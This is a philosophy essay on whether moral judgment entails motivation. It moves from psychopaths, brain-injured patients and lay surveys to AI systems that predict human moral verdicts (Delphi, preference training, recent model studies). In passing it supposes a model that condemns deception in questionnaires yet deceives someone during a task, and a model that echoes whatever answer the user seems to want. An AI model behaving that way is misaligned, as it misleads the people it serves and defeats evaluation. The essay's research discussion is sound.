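One version of the inverted-commas reply might suit these patients better than it suits psychopaths. When a patient says that lying is wrong, he may be reporting not other people's opinion but his own from before the injury, without now making the judgment himself. The dilemma studies make this less plausible. As Cima and colleagues recount, patients with this damage were more willing than other people to endorse pushing the man off the footbridge. Someone who was reciting his old opinions, or everybody else's, should have answered as most people do. The evidence is imperfect because the questions concerned what the patient would do, rather than what he judged to be right, but it gives a reason to think that patients work out their own answers.

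It is also a difficulty for Roskies, who relies on the patients' moral judgments being normal. But the difference seems confined to cases where a repellent act has a large benefit, and people can disagree about those cases without lacking moral concepts.

Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine (2008) raised a better objection, about the kind of judgment the tests elicit. Kohlberg's interviews ask what a fictional husband should do when he can't afford the drug that would save his wife. Internalism, as Kennett and Fine understand it, is about someone's judgment that she herself ought to do a particular thing now. A patient may be good at judging fictional cases but seldom reach a judgment of this second kind. Damasio described a patient who listed many sensible ways of handling a social problem and then remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do. If a patient never concludes that he ought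 to repay a debt today, his failure to feel any inclination to repay it isn't a counterexample to internalism.

But internalism as defined here covers any moral judgment, so a general judgment such as "People ought to repay their debts" should bring some motivation when a debt falls due. These patients also probably reach first-person conclusions sometimes. A man who says "I know I should have rung her, and I didn't" has reached one, if only afterwards. Kennett and Fine have shown that the existing tests don't measure the judgments that matter most, but they haven't shown that the patients can't make those judgments.

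The evidence that patients lack motivation is weaker still. In the skin-conductance experiment, Damasio and his colleagues showed people neutral pictures and disturbing ones, such as scenes of mutilation. The patients responded abnormally when they just looked at the pictures, but much closer to normally when they had to comment on them. Skin conductance measures arousal, and people are motivated to do many things that don't arouse them, such as paying their taxes. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) suggests that the patients behave as they do because they form weaker judgments about what they ought to do and are therefore less strongly moved. If passing impulses outweighed this weak motivation, the patients' lives would be as disorderly as if they had no motivation.

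The patients also make poor decisions about money, work and their own welfare. Because their trouble extends beyond morality, it resembles Agnes's depression more than Patrick's indifference. A conditional internalist can say that they are neither normal nor practically rational, though he then faces the triviality objection again. So the patients add something to the case against unconditional internalism, which cases of depression had already made hard to believe, but little to the case against Smith or Dreier.

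### What lay speakers say

Philosophers on both sides appeal to what we would ordinarily say about an amoralist, and surveys can check whether they are right. Shaun Nichols (2002) used a survey against rationalists like Smith, who think it is a conceptual truth that a rational person is moved by her moral judgments. He told undergraduates about John, a psychopathic criminal of normal intelligence who has hurt and killed people for their money and has no emotional reaction to hurting other people. John says he knows that hurting others is wrong but doesn't care if he does wrong. Nichols asked whether John really understands that hurting others is morally wrong, and nearly 85% said that he does.

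Caj Strandberg and Fredrik Björklund (2013) then asked lay people about agents who make moral statements without being motivated, and found little support for internalism. Björnsson, Eriksson and colleagues, including Strandberg and Björklund, reached a different conclusion in *Motivational internalism and folk intuitions* (2014). Their opening example is a friend who agrees, after a debate, that you both ought to give to charity, but turns out to have no motivation to give even the smallest amount. They tried to replicate Nichols's survey, got quite different results, and found several problems with its design.

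Their main finding is that people are more willing to say that an unmotivated person *understands* that an act is wrong than that he *believes* it. They think that most of their respondents had some internalist conception of moral belief, and that the data are compatible with an overwhelming majority having one. They also suggest that if theory has biased philosophers' intuitions, it has biased externalists' intuitions more.

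The word could make this difference because "Owen understands that eating meat is wrong" may mean only that he has grasped the point of the lecture or knows the rule, and he can do either without agreeing. "Believes" refers to Owen's own opinion. "Understands that" also suggests that what follows is true, so a respondent who thinks that hurting people is wrong may say yes mainly because John has got a fact right. The inverted-commas reply predicts Nichols's result, since John does understand that hurting people is wrong in the sense in which Ines understands that Sunday washing is wrong in the village. The Brains Blog's *Are Psychopaths Responsible?* defends the view that psychopathy is a disorder of moral "appreciation", and appreciating that something is wrong probably takes more than understanding or believing it.

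The effect of the wording doesn't show that internalists are right about belief. We often rightly look at someone's conduct to tell whether he believes what he says. A man who says that the ice is safe but won't step on it probably doesn't believe that it is safe. Respondents who deny that John believes hurting is wrong may be treating his indifference as evidence of insincerity, not as conceptually incompatible with the belief. An externalist can also treat indifference as evidence of insincerity. To separate the two explanations, a survey has to stipulate that the person is sincere, and respondents may not accept the stipulation. They might think that a killer who says he knows killing is wrong is telling the police what they want to hear.

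Derek Leben and Kristine Wilckens (2015) ran three experiments and found that internalist intuitions were not widespread. They also found that people's answers depended significantly on how they evaluated the situation in which someone's motivation didn't match their moral judgment. This is a problem for using the answers as evidence about the concept of moral judgment, because whether Owen has judged that eating meat is wrong can't depend on whether a respondent approves of what he did next. If approval affects the answers, some respondents are probably using the question to praise or criticise him. Leben and Wilckens take their results to undermine internalism, but the results may also reduce our confidence in the surveys that seem to favour externalism, because approval could have affected those answers too.

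Buckwalter and Turri suggested in 2017 that both sides may be partly right. They provide evidence that people ordinarily recognise two kinds of belief. A "thin" belief only requires taking something to be true and storing the information, while a "thick" belief also involves a further attitude, such as caring about the thing or being disposed to act on it. On this account, John thinly but not thickly believes that hurting people is wrong, and the dispute between internalists and externalists could be a false dichotomy that comes from an ambiguity.

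This would explain why the results vary so much with the question. It also fits the way we talk about other matters. A smoker may say that he knows smoking kills, while his wife complains that he doesn't really believe it, and nobody would expect a laboratory test to show which of them is right. But accepting the proposal means granting a good deal to Brink. If there is an ordinary sense in which John believes that hurting people is wrong, just as he believes that Paris is in France, then in that sense moral belief can exist without motivation. The internalist is left with a claim about thick belief, which is true mostly because of what "thick" means.

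### What the data can settle

Psychological evidence can settle whether actual people have the abilities that externalists attribute to the amoralist. It is already evidence against the idea that psychopaths are generally ignorant of moral distinctions. Researchers would need to ask different questions to get better evidence about whether psychopaths use moral words in the inverted-commas sense. They could ask prisoners the questions that distinguished Owen from a reporter, such as whether an act would still be wrong if everyone came to accept it, and add new cases on which there is no common opinion. They would then have to find out whether a prisoner's verdict affected what he did when nobody was watching and doing right required almost no sacrifice.

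If a prisoner held to his moral verdicts for reasons of his own but never acted on them, even when doing so would be easy, the inverted-commas reply would be false of him. An internalist could still say that he had a motive too faint to affect his behaviour, that he was irrational, or that he had tried to make a moral judgment and failed. No experiment can rule out a faint motive, since it can show only that any motive is too weak for its instruments to detect. The other two replies depend on what we decide to count as rationality and as moral judgment. Failing to find such a prisoner would not help internalists much either, because they claim that the connection between moral judgment and motivation is necessary.

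Some of this difficulty comes from treating the question as one about our concept of moral judgment. We could instead use psychology to find out what moral judgment is, as we used chemistry to find out what water is. We would start with clear examples and look for the process that explains them. If that process included an emotional response that also motivates, psychopaths might have a partly impaired capacity for moral judgment. They would then be poor counterexamples to internalism, because it would be unclear whether their verdicts were genuine moral judgments.

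But even if motivation is normally part of the process, it may not be essential. Birds normally fly, but biologists still count penguins as birds. To show that an unmotivated verdict is a different kind of judgment, we would need evidence that it also works differently in other ways, such as not responding to reasons or not generalising to new cases. The frontal patients' conduct changes a great deal, but their moral reasoning seems to stay much the same, apart from a narrow class of dilemmas. This suggests that people can still reason about right and wrong without normal motivation, even if motivation helped them develop that ability.

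Surveys bear more directly on the concept, since internalism is supposed to be a truth about what we mean. Philosophers can't claim that everyone finds the unmoved judge incoherent if a large share of competent speakers don't. But a majority alone can't settle a conceptual question, because people misapply words that they understand. And if "believes that it is wrong" has a thick and a thin sense, a survey can reveal the ambiguity but not which sense a theory of moral judgment should be about. The expressivist's argument works only if the thick sense reveals something about the nature of the state. If we merely withhold the word "belief" from people who don't care, the case is like Tresan's planets, and a cognitivist can still describe John's thin belief.

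## How AI systems are trained to predict human moral verdicts

Ines could pass a test of moral distinctions by reporting what most people think, without judging anything herself. Researchers have built AI systems, called verdict predictors, for much the same task. They are trained to output the moral verdict that people would give on a described case. The large language models behind chatbots can do this too, but their developers train them on far more than moral verdicts and use them for other work. A system's training determines whose opinions its answers depend on.

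### Delphi

The best-known verdict predictor is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in October 2021 as a paper and a public web page. Users typed in an act or a question, and Delphi answered in a few words. According to Nautilus, it called "being adopted" okay, "becoming a robot" bad and "becoming a cyborg" acceptable.

1. They collected descriptions of everyday situations. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* lists among the sources a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the newspaper advice column Dear Abby, and a collection of short moral stories. The researchers condensed each situation to a simple statement, such as "helping a friend" or "helping a friend spread fake news".
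2. They paired each statement with a human verdict. Helping a friend is generally good, and helping a friend spread fake news isn't. The result was a collection of about 1.7 million examples called the Commonsense Norm Bank, which mostly records the opinions of Americans.
3. They took Unicorn, an existing language model specialised in common-sense questions, and adjusted its parameters so that its outputs came closer to the recorded verdicts.
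4. Given a new case, the trained system generates a verdict, either a yes or no or a phrase in plain words.

The preprint, *Can machines learn morality?* (2021), calls Delphi a "descriptive" model trained from the bottom up, meaning that it learns from particular verdicts and not from a moral theory. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues published the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, in 2025. The 90 per cent in Discover's headline is the rate at which Delphi agreed with people's verdicts, so it can't show that the verdicts are right.

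In 2022 Zeerak Talat and colleagues argued that the learning method was poorly suited to the task, that the Norm Bank contained judgments that weren't moral ones, and that short snippets leave out context that moral verdicts depend on. They also disputed the claim that Delphi merely described people's views. The complaint about context is fair, since the Delphi researchers' own example shows that adding three words can turn a good act into a bad one. The complaint about description is also fair, because the page answers "It's wrong" without mentioning the annotators, and a user could easily take that as advice. Since then, attention has largely moved to general language models, which can answer the same questions without a special collection of verdicts.

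### What the training minimises

Given a case, the system assigns each possible verdict a probability, q(verdict | case). Training adjusts the system to minimize the loss, which is the average of −log q(recorded verdict | case) over all the examples. An example adds nothing to the loss when the system gives the recorded verdict a probability of 1, and the amount it adds grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. When the verdict is a phrase, q is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the case and the words before it.

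Suppose 100 villagers label the case "hanging out washing on a Sunday", and 70 say "wrong" and 30 say "fine". If q is the probability that the system gives to "wrong", its average loss on this case is

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The slope of this function is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero when 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, or q = 0.7. The slope is negative below 0.7 and positive above it, so the loss is smallest there. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.611 at q = 0.7, 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.765 at q = 0.9. A system that is 90% confident in "wrong" therefore has a higher loss than one that gives even odds, even though most of the villagers said "wrong".

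The same reasoning works for any share p of annotators and any number of possible verdicts. The average loss equals the annotators' disagreement, which training can't change, plus a measure of how far q is from p. That measure is zero when q matches the share of annotators giving each verdict and positive otherwise.

Suppose the researchers recruit a new pool of 100 annotators, and only 40 say "wrong". The loss becomes −0.4 log q − 0.6 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.4. Predicting 0.7 would now give a loss of 0.865, compared with 0.673 for predicting 0.4. Retraining on the new labels therefore moves the prediction from 0.7 to 0.4, although the act is the same. If the system reports whichever verdict is more likely, its answer changes from "wrong" to "fine".

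The labels don't show why the share fell. The villagers may have changed their minds, or the researchers may have surveyed a nearby town instead or reworded the question. If the researchers combined the two pools, 110 of the 200 annotators would have said "wrong" and the best prediction would be 0.55, which matches neither group.

In practice the match is less exact. Many cases have only one or a few labels, and the system uses the same parameters for every case, so its prediction for one act also depends on the labels for similar acts. This lets it give a verdict on an unlabelled case, such as running a robot lawnmower on a Sunday. Researchers also often reduce the labels for a case to the majority verdict before training. The target is then 1 for the first pool and 0 for the second, and the training data no longer include the 30 villagers who disagreed.

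### From predictor to assistant

Developers first pretrain a general language model, using the same loss but training it to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. The text comes from books, websites and forums, and moral verdicts are scattered through it. After "The minister told them that washing on a Sunday was", the most likely next word may be "wrong", while after "My flatmate laughed at the idea that washing on a Sunday was", the author is probably about to reject that verdict. The model's predictions therefore depend on who seems to be writing, and about whom, rather than on a single pool of annotators.

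Pretraining seems to be enough for a model to organise moral ideas in some way. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models, some only pretrained and some trained further. They found that internal patterns that distinguish concerns such as care and loyalty emerge in pretraining, and that later training alters them selectively.

In the next stage, developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers. They fit a score r to each answer so that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If 70 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. So far the procedure resembles Delphi's, since the scores reflect how raters divide. But developers then train the model to produce answers with high scores, which rewards giving A nearly every time rather than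 70% of the time. They usually limit this effect by adding a penalty for departing too far from the pretrained model.

Developers can also use written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers against a list of principles, and its comparisons replace many human ones. A change to the list would then alter the training signal directly, but a change in annotators' opinions would not. Human opinion still has some influence, because the model that applies the principles was trained on human text.

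The finished model is an assistant that answers moral questions, among others, and may also act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an acting system as a language model plus a "harness", the code that calls the model repeatedly, runs the tools it selects and feeds back the results. Delphi could output that reading a colleague's email is wrong. An assistant with access to a mailbox could output the same verdict and then open the email, so researchers can compare its verdict on an act with what it does.

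### Same verdict, different grounds

In 2025 and 2026 several groups studied more than how often models agree with people. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, selected 500 short cases from ETHICS, an existing benchmark. Three people labelled each case, and for many cases they also chose the grounds for their verdict from a list. Seven models did the same. The three strongest models matched the human majority's verdict in 88 to 89% of cases.

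The people and the models often gave different reasons for their verdicts. Some cases pair a duty with an excuse. In one, a driver who should pay cash at a toll booth says he doesn't have to because he stole the car. The people and the models all rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty, whereas every model marked it as morally wrong. Across this group of cases, the annotators most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), while the strongest models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%). The models also mentioned broken promises much less often than the annotators.

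People also disagree about the grounds for their verdicts. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of grounds by dividing the number of principles in both sets by the number in either. Models overlapped with people only slightly less than people overlapped with each other. In everyday cases, two people overlapped by 0.42 on average, and a person and a model by 0.35. In cases about duties, the figures were 0.27 and 0.24. But two of the strongest models overlapped with each other by 0.69 in everyday cases, which suggests that their training gives them a narrower range of reasons than a group of people has. The study had only five annotators, all with a broadly Central European background, and the grounds that people and models state may not be what produced their verdicts.

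Models can also differ from people in the motives they attribute. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) used published surveys of 125 and 742 people about a physician who discovers fraudulent billing. The physician either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Respondents rated his character and motives on six-point scales, and Wu and Dreher gave five models the same task.

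In the smaller survey, reporting the fraud raised people's average rating of the physician's character by 1.23 points and the models' ratings by between 0.62 and 2.61 points. But people thought the physician who reported it was no keener to help others than the one who kept quiet (a change of −0.01), whereas every model rated him higher on this, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. People also rated him 0.66 points more hostile to his colleague, while the changes in the models' hostility ratings were small or inconsistent. People admired the whistleblower but remained somewhat suspicious of him, and the models' ratings reflected much less of that suspicion. Even if a model matches people's character ratings here, it could therefore fail to match them in a case that depends on motive, such as a doctor who reports a rival out of spite.

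### Context and persona

A verdict may also change when someone adds detail to a case. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) started with 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Other versions of the dilemmas spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the reader's family. Each of 22 models judged every version 60 times.

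On the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. The added details made nearly all of them more likely to break it, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept to the rule more firmly at first shifted about as much as the others.

People's verdicts also shift with context, so the models' shifts don't show that their verdicts are unreliable. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, respondents became 12 points more likely to break the rule when the victims were close to them, about 10 points when the suffering was vivid, and 8 points when the benefit was explicit. Most models shifted most when the benefit was explicit. Agreement with people on the original dilemmas was a poor guide to whether a model's answers would change as people's did. One small model agreed with people on only 35% of the original dilemmas but followed their shifts more closely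 than several models that agreed with them more often. Sauter and Schirmer could also strengthen or weaken a model's response to context by altering its internal activations, which would let a developer set how much context counts.

Many people would defend giving extra weight to one's own family, but other details plainly shouldn't affect a moral verdict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites work by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional material shifted models' verdicts by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. This is stronger evidence of a defect than favoring family, though people's verdicts also vary with their mood.

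The evidence about personas is mixed. Wu and Dreher told their models to answer as respondents with an age, gender and student status chosen to match each human survey. People in the second survey, who heard about the physician second-hand, rated his sense of duty 0.34 points lower than people in the first, while the models' ratings differed by less than 0.1. The surveys also recruited different kinds of people, so the human difference may have nothing to do with how respondents heard the story. Across the models, changing the respondent's age by nearly 16 years moved the average rating by at most 0.22 points. However, Yu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Simmons in which models adapted their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. The findings are compatible, since a model may be able to infer little about someone's moral opinions from age and student status,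 and would be able to infer much more from political allegiance.

### Stated reasons and chosen actions

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, asked whether models' reasons fit their choices. They put six classical dilemmas to 13 models, including Kohlberg's story of the husband who can't afford his wife's drug. Other models then sorted the more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's six stages and placed 86% in the top two, where people appeal to general principles. Kasat, Singh and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of adults reason at those stages, and that about half reason from law and social order.

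For most models, the reasons matched the choices fairly well (an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). But a few, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, often gave principled reasons for choices that the researchers associated with lower stages. Kasat and colleagues call the general pattern "moral ventriloquism". They suggest that training on human preferences teaches models to talk like people with mature moral views, whether or not anything in the models corresponds to that talk.

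The high stages are good evidence for this only if we expect models to develop as children do. A system trained on philosophy books and on raters' preferences could use the language of principle from the start. The mismatch between reasons and choices would be stronger evidence, but Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and the same choice can occur at any stage. One man refuses to steal the drug because he fears prison, and another because he thinks everybody's property deserves respect. So a choice by itself probably doesn't belong to a stage.

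The "actions" in this study were also sentences about what to do, and few studies go further. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference standard such as the opinions of annotators or experts. Only two used interactive scenarios, in which a model's choices change what happens next. Most existing tests would therefore miss a model that says deception is wrong in every questionnaire but deceives someone while carrying out a task.

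### The facsimile problem

Much of this research faces what Julia Haas and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in February 2026, called the facsimile problem. A model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them on the basis of the considerations that make them appropriate. Models' training text contains thousands of discussions of the trolley problem, so a model might answer it sensibly by reasoning about the case or by following a familiar pattern. More answers to similar questions won't show which it did.

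New cases where the familiar answer is wrong may help show whether a model is only following a pattern. Suppose the five people on the main track are already dead. Diverting the trolley would save no one, so a model that still recommends it has probably followed the pattern. A model that passes such tests could still be relying on a subtler pattern, but each test it passes makes that less likely.

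Another approach is to examine the reasoning as well as the answer. For *MoReBench* (2025), Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 scenarios. A model then used these criteria to check other models' reasoning about half of the scenarios. On average, the reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. (These averages are from the paper's results table. Its text gives 77.5% and 41.5%.) Models' scores on mathematics and coding tests did not predict their results.

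Zhu and Lazar replied that this underrates the models. No single answer to a dilemma mentions every relevant consideration, so a low score may reflect only what the model left out. When they asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had, three leading models covered 84 to 89% of what the philosophers had listed. The same models' ordinary answers scored only 68 to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. When they rewrote those criteria more generally, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

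A result in Chiu and colleagues' paper also supports the reply. They had experts write careful analyses of 30 of the cases, and these averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, depending on which conclusion they defended. If good essays by philosophers score that low, the models' scores aren't much evidence that the models reason badly.

In Zhu and Lazar's study, GPT-5.4 proposed the rewritten criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed them, and a third model did the scoring. After the rewriting, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. When an even smaller model wrote its own criteria, they covered 81% of the philosophers' criteria. It seems more likely that the revised test mainly measures whether a model mentions the usual considerations, which it could pick up from text, than that small models reason about ethics almost as well as large ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that a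 model could do well on the test and still fail in a messier setting, where it would have to notice for itself what matters. They also say that their results don't settle whether models reach their verdicts for the right sort of reasons.

Yu and colleagues recorded a model's internal activations while it processed short moral scenarios, and calculated a direction in those activations for each of five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The directions also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled with different concerns. When the researchers pushed the activations along one of the directions, the model's moral outputs shifted in the expected way. This is evidence that the outputs depend on an organised set of distinctions and not just on surface wording. But it doesn't solve the facsimile problem. People react differently to cruelty and to disloyalty, so a system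 that only predicted their verdicts would need the same distinctions to predict well.

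## Does a verdict predictor judge, ascribe or neither?

Suppose a verdict predictor trained on the villagers' labels outputs "That is wrong" for "hanging out washing on a Sunday". The output could be a moral judgment, like Agnes's. It could be an ascription, like Ines's remark, which is true if and only if the villagers count the washing as wrong. Or it could be neither. We can read the air pressure off a barometer, although the barometer makes no claim about the air. In the same way, we might learn what the villagers think from the output, although the system has made no claim about them.

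This last possibility is easy to miss because "it's only predicting what people would say" seems to describe someone reporting an opinion. But Ines can report the villagers' opinion only because she has some idea of who they are and what they think. A system that doesn't represent people and their views can't ascribe verdicts to them, however closely its outputs match theirs.

### What the training target shows

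The case for ascription starts from the training loss, which is lowest when the probability of each verdict equals the share of annotators who gave it. The only error in training is therefore a departure from the annotators' opinion, and the checks that distinguished Ines from Agnes seem to put the predictor with Ines. The developers consult the annotators to find out whether an output is correct, and if the annotators change their minds, the old output becomes an error. Training never rewards a verdict that the annotators would reject, so the question "They call it wrong, but is it?" never comes up. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, imagines a model trained on texts from before the American Civil War, which might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape from slavery. The output would be correct as a prediction of what most of those writers would have said.

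Agnes's childhood is a problem for this argument. When she was three, her parents corrected her whenever she called something fine that they thought wrong, relying only on their own opinions. If the argument were sound, Agnes would only ever have reported her parents' views. Everybody learns moral words from other people's verdicts, so by the same reasoning nobody would ever have made a moral judgment, and there would be no moral opinions to report.

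Agnes also differed from a predictor in that her parents gave her reasons, she saw other children cry, and at fifteen she could tell her parents that they were mistaken. But these differences concern what else she learned and what she became able to do. We can't tell from a predictor's training target whether it lacks the same abilities, so we would have to find out another way.

The loss doesn't depend on what the labels mean. Suppose radiologists label X-rays "tumour" or "clear" and a system learns to match them. The training would be the same whether its outputs were predictions of what radiologists would write or claims about patients. If the system has learned the right patterns, it may flag tumours that the radiologists missed. A biopsy can confirm a tumour, but we have no comparable test for wrongness, so it is much harder to tell when a system trained on moral verdicts has improved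 on its annotators. That makes its outputs hard to check, but it doesn't show that they are about the annotators.

Whether a predictor ascribes verdicts depends on whether it represents people, which some kinds of training encourage more than others. If a classifier gets all its labels from the same villagers, tracking them can't improve its predictions, because they are the same in every case. Only features of the acts help, such as whether it is Sunday and whether somebody is working. The classifier therefore probably doesn't represent the villagers, in which case it isn't ascribing verdicts to them. A model that learns from books and forums predicts better if it tracks whose opinion a passage expresses, so it has at least the representations that ascription needs.

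Even so, a model's output may not express what it represents. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) draws this distinction for the motives that people attribute to a whistleblower. A model that attributes more of some motive than people do may represent more of that motive, or it may represent no more than people do and add the rest when it answers. Likewise, a model might represent most people as tolerating Sunday washing and still output "That is wrong" because its raters preferred cautious advice. That output would be hard to call a report of what most people think.

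Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, denies that chatbots make moral claims at all. He relies on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that someone who calls an act wrong makes a claim she expects others could accept, and that such claims rest on relationships between people who share a social world. Chatbots have no such relationships, so on Monti's view any competence they have derives from claims that people made in the training texts. But this dependence alone doesn't rule out ascription, because Ines's remarks also depend on villagers who judge for themselves. Monti's conclusion rests on the further idea that a speaker must be able to reflect on her own conduct and redirect it. Two other writers give this idea more weight.

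### Distance and commitment

Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, argues that a system trained to predict people's verdicts would not be making moral judgments. He thinks that moral thought lets us step back from our own motives. A person can ask whether what she feels like doing would be right, and her answer matters to what she does. A predictor doesn't step back from its motives in this way. Sparks also worries that relying on predictors would freeze moral opinion as it stood among imperfect people at one time and place.

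Sparks has a similar complaint about agents that learn by maximising a reward, since they can't question the reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed machines that begin uncertain about what people want and learn it by observing them. Sparks replies that even a machine certain of people's preferences should be able to ask whether it is right to satisfy them. At various times, most people preferred to keep others in subservient roles because of their race or gender.

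This explains well why it is odd to credit a bare classifier with moral judgments, but it is less decisive about an assistant. Sparks treats the signal that trains a system as the goal of the resulting system. But Agnes's parents trained her partly by approval, and she doesn't keep the Sabbath to win approval. We need experiments to find out what an assistant can question after training, and Sparks himself sees no reason to think that machines could never make moral judgments.

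Sparks also combines two abilities, and Owen has only one of them. Owen can stand back from his liking for bacon, ask whether eating it is right, and reach an answer, but the answer makes no difference to what he does. An internalist will say that he hasn't judged, but an externalist can accept Sparks's requirement of distance and reject the requirement that the answer matter.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models commit themselves to anything. His main conclusion is that they aren't morally responsible, because responsibility requires an agent that owns its actions and can answer for them. He thinks a model's outputs are like a thermometer's readings. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it. A model may generate the claim that people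 ought to keep promises in one context, and later a justification for breaking them. According to Keshet, it can't reconcile these outputs or regard either as binding.

If Keshet is right, the model isn't ascribing verdicts either. When Ines tells Tom that Sunday washing is wrong, she commits herself to a claim about the villagers, which she has to take back if they turn out not to mind. A system that can't be committed to any claim can't make a claim like hers. Keshet's argument therefore supports the thermometer reading of "That is wrong", not the common view that language models only report what people think.

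Parts of Keshet's argument are weak. A four-year-old can think that hitting is wrong before she is responsible for much, so a lack of responsibility doesn't show a lack of judgment. Keshet describes training as next-word prediction in which the model never samples from its own outputs. That is true of pretraining, but developers usually then reward whole answers that the model has produced. He replies to functionalists, who define a mental state by its causal role, that matching people's inputs and outputs isn't enough. Most functionalists would agree, because a causal role includes what happens between input and output.

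His promises example is stronger because we can investigate it. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites evidence of a systematic gap between the principles models state and the verdicts they give on cases. People are inconsistent too, so it matters how a model responds when shown both outputs. If it withdrew one and kept to the revision in later cases, it would be behaving as committed people do. If it went along with whichever answer the user seemed to want, Keshet's description would fit it.

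Brophy sets these questions aside, assumes that language models have no moral understanding, and asks what would make one acceptable for work with moral consequences, such as running a driverless bus. He proposes ten criteria based on a system's observable behaviour, including agreement with widely accepted principles, sensitivity to context, recognition of reasonable disagreement, openness to correction, and the imagination to criticise flawed norms. A system's explanations need only be "sound confabulation", which justifies the verdict even if it doesn't describe what produced it. He answers the objection that this is moral fakery by arguing that people often construct their reasons afterwards too, and that responsible use depends on whether the system behaves acceptably.

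That is a sensible way to decide whether to put a system on the road, but Ines could satisfy most of these criteria in the village without judging anything. She could also satisfy a definition in *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), on which moral competence is the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. Moral imagination is the main exception among the criteria. Someone who only reported the code of Huck's neighbours would say that Huck ought to turn Jim in, so a system that supported Huck would be doing something other than reporting that code. Moral imagination can conflict with openness to correction, since the people who correct a system may share the flawed norm.

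### Five theories and three systems

What counts as a moral judgment differs from theory to theory, and so may the answer for a given system. Consider three:

- a classifier that outputs "wrong" or "fine" and does nothing else
- an assistant whose verdicts guide what it does, so that it usually refuses to help with acts it calls wrong
- the same model when a user has told it to speak as Agnes

The classifier fails Hare's assent test because it accepts no commands. The assistant comes closer, since its refusal looks like obedience to "Let me not help with this". But whenever it helps with an act it has called wrong and could have refused, Hare would have to say that it used "wrong" in inverted commas or without full commitment in some other way. When the model speaks as Agnes, it resembles the actor on stage in Hare's example.

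On Brink's view, moral judgment requires a belief that something is wrong but not motivation, so removing the assistant's refusals would not affect whether it judges. The classifier's lack of motives doesn't rule out judgment either, but it is doubtful that the classifier has beliefs about wrongness. Smith's blind speaker uses colour words reliably, which doesn't settle whether she has colour concepts. The classifier can do even less with "wrong" than she can with "green", because it can't draw any conclusion from the word or recognise an objection to its use.

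On Smith's account, the classifier can't judge, because it has no wants. An assistant that has wants, and beliefs about what it would want if it were fully rational, can make moral judgments and sometimes act against them. If it did act against them, Smith would call it irrational but wouldn't need to deny that it had judged.

Communal internalism has a stranger consequence, since its answer depends on who belongs to a system's community. If a classifier's community is the villagers whose labels it learned from, its own lack of motivation doesn't matter, and it is in Patrick's position. If its community is other classifiers, it is in the position of Lenman's moral scientists. Nobody designed the communal view for such cases, and I see no obvious way to choose between these answers.

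Expressivists take a moral judgment to be an attitude, such as disapproval or an intention. The assistant is the best candidate for making moral judgments on this view, because a state that makes it refuse, warn and choose differently does much of what disapproval does in a person. Whether that state is an attitude depends on whether attitudes also require something else, such as feeling. Expressivists who think of moral judgments as plans may require less than those who think of them as emotions.

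| Theory | Classifier that only labels | Assistant whose verdicts guide what it does | Same model speaking as Agnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | No, it accepts no command | Yes, if it accepts the command and acts on it when it can | No, it is like an actor |
| Brink's externalism | Only if it has beliefs about wrongness, which is doubtful | Yes, if its verdicts are beliefs, whatever it does | No, unless the model believes it too |
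| Smith | No, it has no wants | Yes, if it has beliefs about its rational wants, even if it fails to act | No, the belief is Agnes's |
| Communal internalism | Depends on its community, and on whether it has beliefs | Yes, if its verdicts are beliefs and it belongs to a community that they generally move | No, unless the model believes it too |
| Expressivism | No, it has no attitude | Yes, if the state that guides it is an attitude | No, the attitude is Agnes's |

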